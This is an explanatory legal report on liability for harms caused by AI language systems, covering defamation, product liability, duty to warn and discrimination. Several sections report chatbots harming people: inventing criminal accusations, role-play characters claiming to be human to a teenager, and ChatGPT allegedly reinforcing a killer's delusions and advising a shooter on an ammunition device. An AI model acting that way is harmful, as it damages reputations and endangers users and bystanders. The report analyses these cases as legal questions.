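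Starbuck's case against Google also depends on warnings he says he gave several times over two years. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss. Such a motion tests whether the claimant would have a case if the alleged facts were true. Adams described AI defamation as "a new frontier", but decided the motion on ordinary precedents and left the novel questions for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

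One of those questions is whether Google deliberately built bias against Starbuck into its model. His source is the chatbot itself. Before any evidence had been exchanged, Adams declined to rule out that the system could review its own programming, which was generous to the claim. A language model can generate a false account of its own training as easily as a false criminal record, so Starbuck will need better evidence at trial.

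### Harm

Walters testified that he had suffered no actual loss. Judge Cason held that he also could not recover presumed damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. When a statement concerns a matter of public interest, American law often restricts presumed damages to claimants who prove actual malice. Most people without a measurable loss will therefore struggle to recover anything.

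Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor, is in a better position because customers told it why they had left. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Former customers said they had seen a claim on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed. The company sued in March 2025 and put its loss for 2024 alone at $24.7 million.

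The plaintiff is claiming between $110 million and $210 million, while the cancelled contracts it has documented come to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Quinn Emanuel. The rest will be harder to prove. Google tried to move the case to federal court, which large companies usually prefer, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled in January 2026 that it had asked too late, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported. The case returned to state court and was still in its pre-trial phase in February.

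Ashley MacIsaac also had an identifiable loss, the concert that the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled. He said Google's summary had attributed offences to him that included sexual assault and luring a child online (The Canadian Press, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026). His claim against Google ended without a ruling when he filed a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026 (Powless, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026). Claimants withdraw for many reasons, including settlement and cost, so his withdrawal is weak evidence of how strong his case was.

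The woman in Leeds could cite her £1,000 in extra rent as a financial loss if the letting agent told her about the summary. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 would also require her to show serious harm to her reputation.

### The Munich judgment

The Munich publishers had more success than any of the North American claimants. In January 2026, searching for their online shop, Verlagshaus24, together with *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam") produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding that word. The Overviews linked the publishers to unrelated companies accused of luring customers into subscriptions. Their first cited source was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher.

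The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Two weeks later Google asked for more information.

In court, Google relied on the lenient rules that German judges apply to ordinary search engines. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, explains that German law distinguishes direct from indirect responsibility for an infringement. A search engine that lists other people's pages is only indirectly responsible, and must act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google said its Overviews simply displayed third-party information in response to a query.

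The Munich Regional Court I rejected this on 28 May 2026 and held that the Overviews were Google's own content. Google's system had restated the search results in new words and under new headings, and had added a list of the scam's typical features and advice on what to do. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Above all, the court held, the Overviews contained accusations that did not appear on any of the linked pages.

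The Munich court also explained why the leniency towards search engines should not apply to Overviews. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had justified that leniency in 2018 partly by arguing that people could not use the internet sensibly without search engines. The Munich court reasoned that lists of links already meet this need, so Overviews are a convenience. A search engine also can't investigate every page it finds, whereas Google can compare an Overview with the pages it is based on.

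The court also argued that the lenient rules would leave many people harmed by a plausible falsehood with nobody to sue. They could not sue the websites, which had never made the accusation, and Google would have to act only if the statement was obviously unlawful. This argument is especially important for people who never used the system.

The court left open whether Google is responsible from the moment a false Overview appears, because the publishers had complained twice. It suggested that the duty to check might begin only when someone complains. A duty to check after any complaint is still stricter than the search-engine rule, which covers only obvious violations.

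The publishers won an interim injunction, a temporary order pending any full trial. It forbids Google from repeating a list of statements about them, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach or, as a last resort, detention of its managers. Two of their requests failed, and Google has to pay 80% of the court costs. By the time the court ruled, Google's system was producing a different text that warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The court still granted the order because the old text could return and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it did.

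The publishers received no damages, and any fine would go to the state. Their kind of injunction does not require fault, while damages in German law normally require at least negligence. The court therefore did not have to consider whether a developer that takes ordinary precautions against false statements is still at fault when one appears, which is the question on which Walters lost.

The injunction may not last. Google said in June that it planned to appeal, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) also reports that Google opposes the ruling.

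Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability for generated text. In September 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights, the basis of the Munich decision, to a statement a chatbot had made up. But courts in Frankfurt and Hamm relied on competition law, which an ordinary person falsely said to have a criminal record usually can't invoke. According to PPC Land, the Frankfurt claim failed because the Overview wasn't false. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling should carry far more weight than any of these decisions.

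### Section 230 and the EU hosting exemption

In the United States, companies may have a defence even when a statement meets every element of defamation. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone writes on Facebook that a neighbour is a thief, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. How this applies to AI-generated text was still unsettled in February 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

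The nearest EU rule is Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. It exempts a company from liability for information it stores at a user's request, as long as the company doesn't know the information is illegal and removes it promptly after finding out.

The argument for extending these exemptions to AI summaries is that the underlying facts come from other people's websites and the user chooses the question. The company also cannot review every answer in advance. *AI and Liability*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog that first appeared in The Guardian, estimates that 16,000 false summaries are produced a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. This is probably too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but people could not check them all even if the true number were a small fraction of that.

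The essay nevertheless argues for liability. It compares the writer of a summary to a newspaper, which is liable for the words it chooses, unlike a phone company, which only carries a conversation. The essay accepts that any AI products that cannot survive with that liability should disappear. Google told the Munich court that liability could make AI in search impossible, but the judges found that Google had offered nothing to support this.

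A sensible approach would be to look at where the false statement came from. When a summary accurately repeats a newspaper's false accusation, there is another content provider, and the victim can sue the newspaper, so an exemption does limited damage. When the model has invented the accusation, there is no other provider, and it is hard to see how Section 230 could apply. Mixed-up identities like Battle's are closer to invention, because each fact has a source but the false statement comes from combining them.

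The EU exemption restricts damages more than injunctions. The Munich court held that Google could not use it because an Overview is more than stored third-party content. The court added that Article 6 allows national courts to order a company to stop an infringement even when the exemption applies. If a higher court classified Overviews as hosted content, victims could still seek injunctions, but would find it much harder to get damages for the period before they complained.

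### Do warnings protect the company?

Google's other main defence is that people know not to rely on AI for facts. In the Keene case, it told the court in January 2026 that, because of the attached disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that its Overviews conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The September ruling did not settle the point, because the parties dispute whether a disclaimer appeared.

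In Munich, Google argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with more research. German press law already protects people against false headlines that casual readers see without reading the article. The judges noted that Overviews would lose much of their value if everyone had to check every link. They found nothing in the text itself to indicate that it might be unreliable, so they did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have changed the result.

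People do act on these summaries, as the organisers of MacIsaac's concert did. Even a reader who doubts a summary can harm the person it describes. A letting agent who thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that an applicant has a fraud conviction may still choose somebody else, because the agent loses nothing by doing so. Courts that ask only whether a reasonable reader would believe the statement will miss this kind of loss.

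The defence is strongest when a warning is specific, as in the Walters case, where the output included a warning that ChatGPT could not open the document it was supposed to summarise. A general notice that AI can make mistakes does not identify which sentence to doubt. If such notices were enough, a newspaper could avoid liability for false stories by printing one on its front page.

### The free-speech objection

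Companies facing liability may also suppress true statements, because blocking an answer is easier than checking it. American law requires public figures to prove actual malice for a similar reason, to keep fear of lawsuits from silencing accurate criticism of them.

The Munich judges accepted that Google can rely on the German constitution's protection of opinions, but gave its interest little weight because they considered the disputed opinion the product of an algorithm, not an expression of anyone's conviction, and the Overviews mainly a business activity. This reasoning is persuasive about Google's interest as a speaker, but barely addresses the interests of people searching for information. Google had submitted customer reviews complaining of poor service and undelivered subscriptions, but the judges held that it had to prove the damaging factual claims and that anonymous reviews were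 not enough. A business with many dissatisfied customers could use the same reasoning to have an accurate summary of their complaints removed.

Some of this concern is about badly written new laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislatures tend to overreact to new technologies and that long-standing general principles, including tort law, can usually deal with them. Judge Adams's reliance on ordinary precedents fits this view. A special immunity for AI companies would fit it less well, because it would also be a law written for one technology.

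Protecting private individuals restricts free speech less, because the public seldom needs a chatbot's account of a stranger's criminal record. Developers can train models to decline such requests. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss research institutions, its developers tested by hand whether the models would defame private people in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). One test used a question about a nonexistent lawsuit, and another checked for biographies that identified a real person but contained errors.

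Results varied between languages and names, but most answers were refusals to give a biography. The rest included disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to a real person. The models rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian, which was included as a language with relatively little training data. The researchers give no counts for these tests. They released the models anyway, judging them better than other open models in common use.

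The exception suggests that people are more exposed to false accusations when those around them use a language that developers support poorly. It could also matter in a negligence claim. OpenAI's precautions helped it win in Georgia, but a developer whose own tests found weaker protection in Serbian would find it harder to show that it took reasonable care to protect people accused in that language.

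## When is a language system a defective product, and can a bystander claim?

Defamation law only protects reputations. When a chatbot's output contributes to an injury or death, claimants turn to product liability and negligence, arguing that the company failed to build or run its system safely. Many affected non-users would be *bystanders* in such a claim, meaning people injured by a product they neither bought nor used.

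### Design defects, missing warnings and carelessness

A product has a *design defect* if it is unsafe as designed, so that every copy has the same fault. American courts commonly ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT about suicide, rely on the first test in their case against OpenAI, according to Ayanian in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

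*Failure to warn* means the maker did not tell people about a danger they would not notice themselves. In a negligence claim, evidence of rushed testing or ignored complaints matters most.

Warnings to users do little for bystanders, who never see them. In cases about violence, lawyers also use "duty to warn" to mean a duty to alert the police or the intended victim. A company that fully warned its users could still breach that duty, if it exists.

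Strict product liability works better for bystanders. California's Supreme Court extended it to bystanders in 1969, in a case about a defective car that hit another one. The court reasoned that they need even more protection than buyers, because they have no chance to inspect the product or choose a safer one. A bystander therefore doesn't need a relationship with the maker, but must persuade the court that what caused the injury was a product.

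### Product, service or speech?

A person injured by a service usually has to prove that the company was careless. If the harm came from speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution may defeat the claim, whether it concerns a product or a service. A chatbot resembles a product because a company designs and distributes it, a service because customers subscribe to it, and speech because its output is text.

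Ayanian notes that American courts have typically viewed software as a service. But the California decision cited for this is from 1984 and concerned tax on programs supplied on punch cards, so it is a poor guide to a chatbot company's liability to a bereaved family.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* opened this route for users' families. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The app lets people talk to invented characters, and app stores then rated it suitable for children of 12. What follows are Garcia's allegations, as set out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025).

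Sewell talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones* and came to believe he was in love with one of them. The characters imitated typing and nervous hesitation, and many insisted, when users asked, that they were real people. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character and killed himself.

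Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and later licensed the technology. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the second argument as distinguishing software from tangible goods.

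On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected both arguments for the time being. She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. On free speech, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", Futurism reported. The wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims went ahead against the company, its founders and Google, but a claim for intentionally causing emotional distress failed, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

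The line between a defect in the app and an idea expressed within it is harder to draw than the ruling suggests. Programming a character to insist that it is human looks like a design choice, while a character's remark about death looks like expression. But developers change what a language model writes by changing how they train it, so a lawyer can restate almost any complaint about a chatbot's words as a complaint about its design. This helps claimants survive a motion to dismiss, but at trial they would have to identify a particular design choice and show that a different one would have prevented the death.

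FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objects that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades, and that Conway's analysis of the First Amendment was cursory (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because a film is the same for every viewer, whereas Character.AI generated new replies to one child over ten months, and the company could have interrupted the exchange at any point.

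The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other courts can follow Conway's reasoning but aren't bound by it.

### Victims whose attackers used a chatbot

Sewell was a user. The claims below come from people who were not, and most involve a killing that somebody else committed.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco in December 2025, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court there on 29 December. According to his estate's complaint, ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that his brain contained computer chips, and that enemies, including people he knew, were trying to assassinate him (Courthouse News). Adams's estate alleges that Sam Altman overrode safety objections to rush the product out, and that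 Microsoft approved a 2024 version despite knowing that testing had been cut short (Fortune).

Both estates claim strict liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to the Daily Journal (2026). In February 2026 a California judge ordered the Adams case to be coordinated with at least eight others, including the Raine family's, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court, 2026). In April the federal judge refused to pause the Soelberg case during the state proceedings, because he doubted they would settle every issue in it. Neither order decided whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused the deaths.

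In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of those killed, sued OpenAI and the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, in May 2026. The family alleges that Ikner had talked to ChatGPT for months about mass shootings, his weapons and when the student union was busiest, and that the chatbot never flagged or escalated the conversations. They want both compensatory and punitive damages (Claims Journal, 2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal (PBS).

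A survivor, Reese Gourley, brought a second federal case in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn, and in October a victim's widow told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

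On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police about the banned account, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

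The main theory against OpenAI is negligence, for failing to report the shooter. Thirty new plaintiffs in September brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province has since sued as well.

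OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the cases so that courts in British Columbia could hear them, since the witnesses and records are there and the attack raises questions about local policing, schools and gun control. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's. The argument is reasonable, but the province's own decision to sue in California weakens it somewhat.

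On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had objected, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and an American statute on stored communications. The judge found that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown the statute applied to ChatGPT. The order doesn't decide liability, but it is significant for non-users, who rarely get such records.

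In a smaller case, a non-user has already obtained some protection. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, fearing that an ex-boyfriend just released from a mental health facility would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give his chat logs to her lawyers within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her claim was easier in one respect because she wanted to prevent an attack, so she did not yet have to prove that ChatGPT had caused one.

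### Does a chatbot company owe strangers protection?

American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime, but it makes exceptions for special relationships. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The victims' families want courts to treat a chatbot company similarly.

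OpenAI's case against a duty to report is fairly strong when the company has only a user's questions to go on. Novelists, students and worried parents also ask about mass shootings, and their questions may look much like a killer's. If silence could cost the company millions, it would report many harmless people. Those reports would probably affect some groups more than others. Filters already misread African-American English as offensive, and a police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. A broad duty to report could therefore harm some of the groups that find recourse hardest to get.

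Claimants have a stronger case when the company already knew about a particular person. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had found Van Rootselaar's account worrying enough to ban. OpenAI can still argue that it did not foresee this attack, but it can hardly say that nothing distinguished Van Rootselaar from other users.

Bystanders also have a stronger claim when the system helped the person who harmed them, because courts are more willing to impose liability for adding to a danger than for failing to prevent one. According to a *Mother Jones* report that CP24 summarises, ChatGPT praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made and later advised her on improving it. If the logs confirm this, the families could argue that OpenAI's system added to the danger, whether or not the company had a duty to call the police.

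Even if the company owed a duty, it can argue that the attacker caused the harm. A deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation because the criminal chose to commit it. But a burglar's free choice does not excuse a landlord who ignored a broken front door, because locks are supposed to prevent burglary. The families can similarly argue that developers train chatbots to refuse help with violence because they foresee violent users, so an attack by such a user is the very risk that made weak safeguards careless.

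The three killings raise different problems of proof:

- **Adams:** the alleged influence on the killer is greatest here, but no published conversation discusses killing her, which makes her death harder to foresee.
- **Florida State University:** if OpenAI is right that ChatGPT only repeated public facts, it will argue that the gunman could have found them anyway. Answers of this kind are also closest to the "ideas or expressions" that Judge Conway left outside product liability. The family's complaint about missing alerts fits her ruling better.
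- **Tumbler Ridge:** the company had the clearest warning, but about eight months passed between the ban and the attack. The families will have to show that a report to the police would probably have made a difference.

Ayanian explains that California's test for causation is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A harm can have several such factors, so the attacker's guilt doesn't automatically clear the company. A narrow duty to act when a company's own staff have identified a dangerous user seems to have the best chance in court. It would protect fewer people than the claimants want, and it could discourage companies from looking for dangerous users unless courts also held them responsible for what they should have noticed.

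### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The rules apply to both free and paid products, but not to open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

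The Directive applies to products that first reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text set the cut-off one day later, but the European Union corrected it in May 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, although a company that substantially modifies an older system through an update or continued learning is treated as releasing a new product. This will matter for chatbots because their developers change them every few months.

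Bystanders can claim, because Article 5 of the Directive gives the right to compensation to "any natural person" who suffers damage from a defective product, without requiring them to have bought or used it. Relatives who suffer because of a family member's injury can also claim if national law allows it. Companies cannot claim. A manufacturer cannot limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so a $100 cap in a chatbot's terms would have no effect on a claim under the Directive.

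An organisation that only uses a system on people is usually not liable under these rules. A hospital or recruiter counts as a manufacturer only in cases such as developing the software for its own use, selling it under its own name, or substantially modifying it and putting it into service. Otherwise, the claimant has to pursue the developer or, if the developer is outside the EU, the importer or another of its representatives there. This spares a small deployer from paying for a fault it could not fix. But if the deployer caused the harm by using a sound product carelessly, the claimant has to claim under a different law.

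A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, labelling and foreseeable use, and the needs of the group it is meant for. The public's expectations could be a difficult standard for a claimant who speaks a minority dialect, because the developer may argue that its system is safe for almost everyone. The claimant's best answer would be that the developer offered the system to speakers of that dialect too.

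General warnings that AI can make mistakes will give developers little protection, since recital 31 states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, guide interpretation but are not rules. A manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party's conduct contributed to the damage. This rule would help victims of an attack in Europe like the one in Tumbler Ridge, but they would still have to establish that the chatbot was defective and that the defect helped cause their injuries.

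### Evidence and presumptions

Adams's estate had trouble getting her son's chats. Under Article 9 of the Directive, a claimant with enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant material. The order must be proportionate, and judges can keep trade secrets confidential, but a company can't refuse just because the material is a trade secret. The court can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

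The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 eases this through presumptions, which the defendant can rebut:

| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
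| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, causation or both |

The last presumption is the most useful in AI cases. Under Recital 48, machine learning is an example of complexity, and a claimant does not need to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, which may require an expert.

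A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be hard to use for invented facts or mistranslations, since researchers have documented both for years.

### Which countries have adopted the rules?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts: Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. The German, Slovak and Dutch bills were the furthest along and on course for adoption in the autumn. Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania had taken first steps. Greece,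 Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Countries are supposed to adopt the same level of protection, but some differences remain. Finland will not allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, and the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier to use the presumption that applies when proof is difficult. Compensation for pain and suffering still depends on national law.

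Delay could hurt claimants because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the claimant may be able to take the longer route of seeking compensation from the state.

### A mistranslated medicine label

Article 6 allows compensation only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Property and data that people use purely for work do not count. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. Two invented cases, both set in Vilnius in 2027, show how much a claim depends on this list.

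In the first, a pharmaceutical company uses translation software to produce the Lithuanian label for a new painkiller. The dose in the English original is one tablet every twelve hours, but in the translation it is one every two hours. A patient follows the label and takes six times the correct dose. The overdose damages her kidneys. She spends ten days in hospital, loses €3,000 in wages and pays €400 in medical costs.

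She has a good claim against the pharmaceutical company. The medicine is a product, and under Article 7 its labelling can make it defective. A label that leads patients to take an overdose clearly falls below the safety they are entitled to expect. If kidney damage is typical of such an overdose, the court will presume causation unless the company rebuts it. The company can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the software, and any Lithuanian proofreader could have discovered the error. She can recover the full €3,400, plus money for pain and suffering as far as Lithuanian law allows.

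The claim is harder if the label is correct and the error occurs later. Suppose a Ukrainian refugee can't read Lithuanian, and the pharmacist translates the label for her with a phone app, which makes the same mistake. In this case the medicine isn't defective, but she could sue the pharmacist for negligence, or the app's developer under the Directive.

The developer would probably argue that the translation is information, which recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice, applying the old rules, held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The refugee could reply that the app, unlike a newspaper, is software, which the same recital says can cause damage through its execution. Her argument seems better, because the developer supplied the app to translate. Until a court rules, though, migrants who rely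 on general translation apps have a less certain claim than patients who can read the label themselves.

### A mistranscribed interview

In the second case, a nurse from Vilnius's Polish minority applies for a job at a private clinic. In a recorded interview she says in Lithuanian that she has eleven years' experience. Because of her accent, the software transcribes this as "one year". The clinic requires five, so its screening program rejects her. She spends six months out of work before finding another job, and loses €14,400 in salary.

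In some ways her evidence is better than the patient's. The recording proves the error, and the clinic's records show that she lost the job because of it. The transcription software is a product, and she is entitled to claim even though the clinic chose it. But her claim fails under Article 6 because a lost salary without an injury is pure economic loss. It would still fail if she showed that the software makes more errors with Polish accents, because Article 6 does not list discrimination as compensable damage either.

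She might recover something if the rejection caused a diagnosed depression. The Directive would then cover the cost of her treatment and the income she lost through illness, but not the salary she lost because the clinic turned her down. She would also have to persuade the court that a transcription tool's accuracy is a matter of safety, which the court might well doubt.

One argument for leaving such losses out is that strict liability for every lost opportunity could expose a developer to claims from thousands of rejected applicants, including many who would not have been hired anyway. Discrimination law also has its own tests for deciding which rejections are unlawful. However, people are much more likely to lose jobs, homes or benefits because of language technology than to be physically injured by it. The EU has also withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove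 fault in claims over AI. The nurse keeps her rights under other laws, but she would have to claim without the Directive's presumptions or disclosure rules.

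## What can people do when a language system costs them a job or a place at university?

The nurse in Vilnius, whose eleven years of experience became "one year" in a transcript, could not use the EU's product liability rules because she had lost a salary but had not been injured. Discrimination law does cover lost salaries. It also allows a claim when nobody meant to discriminate, which matters here because few clinics that use transcription software intend to exclude people with Polish accents.

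### How a disparate impact claim works

In the United States, the main statute on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability. Under Title VII, a claimant must belong to a protected group and show that a particular practice disadvantages it. The employer then has to justify the practice. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

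Suppose a call centre in Ohio asks all applicants to record answers to a set of questions. Software transcribes the recordings and scores the transcripts, and only applicants who pass meet a recruiter.

| Applicants | Took the interview | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Black | 100 | 42 | 42% |

Black applicants' pass rate of 42%, divided by the comparison group's 60%, gives a ratio of 0.70. Under the *four-fifths rule*, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of a disparity. Black applicants would have needed a pass rate of at least 48% to reach 0.80.

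The rule is only a rough guide, so courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Here the gap is about three standard deviations, which chance would produce roughly twice in a thousand. If only 35 people had applied, and 15 of the 25 white applicants and 4 of the 10 Black applicants had passed, the ratio would be worse, at 0.67, but chance could easily explain it. People rejected by small employers may therefore have no usable statistics, even if the software works very badly.

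To justify the interview, the call centre must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It would probably argue that customers need to understand its staff. That aim is legitimate, but the transcript shows how well the software transcribed the applicant's speech, and the software may garble the speech of someone callers understand easily. The company would need evidence that high scores predict good work on the phone. Even with that evidence, the claimant could propose that a recruiter listen to any recording the software had trouble transcribing.

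Winning a claim might not bring much money. If Black applicants had passed at the white rate, 18 more would have met a recruiter, but nobody can tell which 18 of the 58 who failed. Suppose the company hires one in six of those who pass, so the group lost three jobs because of the disparity. If each job paid $36,000 a year and the claim covers one year, a court could divide $108,000 among the 58, or about $1,860 each, before deducting what they earned elsewhere. Title VII allows back pay and hiring orders in disparate impact cases, but it allows damages for distress only when the discrimination was intentional.

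### The burden of proof in the EU

In the EU, people claiming indirect discrimination, the equivalent of disparate impact, can use statistics but don't always need them. EU law has no four-fifths rule. One directive covers racial and ethnic origin in employment and education. Another covers disability, age, religion and sexual orientation, but only in employment.

The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that it did not discriminate. The nurse's recording and the faulty transcript, together with tests showing more errors with Polish accents, would probably be enough to raise that presumption. The clinic would then have to justify using the software. Pleading ignorance of how the software works would be risky, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that an employer with an opaque pay system had to prove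 the system was not discriminatory once women showed that they earned less than men on average.

If the nurse won, she could seek her €14,400 in lost salary and possibly something for distress, although national law determines the amounts.

The shift doesn't help an applicant who has no facts to begin with, and few applicants have evidence like the nurse's recording. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, without an interview. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired somebody else, or why. The court said that a refusal to give any information could count towards the presumption of discrimination, but would not necessarily be enough.

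### Accent and dialect

Discrimination statutes rarely list accent or dialect, so a claimant has to connect her speech to race, national origin or disability. This is easiest with a foreign accent. US federal rules on national origin discrimination have long included a group's linguistic characteristics. But the claimant can still lose if the employer can justify its decision. Manuel Fragante, a Filipino immigrant, came top of 721 people in a written test for a clerk's job in Honolulu, but the city rejected him after an interview because of his accent. In 1989 a federal appeals court accepted that accent and national origin are closely linked, but ruled for the city because the job involved talking to the public.

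The connection is weaker when a dialect's speakers come from more than one group. *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities*, by Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), adopts a definition of African American Language as a variety used by many but not all African Americans, and by some other people. An employer could use that definition to argue that its software reacts to a way of speaking rather than to race. Statistics like those from the Ohio call centre largely rebut this argument because they compare racial groups directly, whatever causes the gap.

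The law usually does not protect regional accents. *Language variation and algorithmic bias* (Markl, 2022) found that Google's and Amazon's speech recognition performed substantially worse for second-language speakers and speakers of some regional varieties of British English. A Glaswegian might argue that her accent marks her as Scottish, which British courts accept as a national origin, but a Liverpudlian whose speech is misrecognised just as often has no equivalent argument. German courts have been similarly strict. In 2010 a woman sued a company in Stuttgart that had returned her CV marked "Ossi", slang for an East German, beside a minus sign. The labour court rejected her claim because East Germans are not an ethnic group.

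### What error rates can prove

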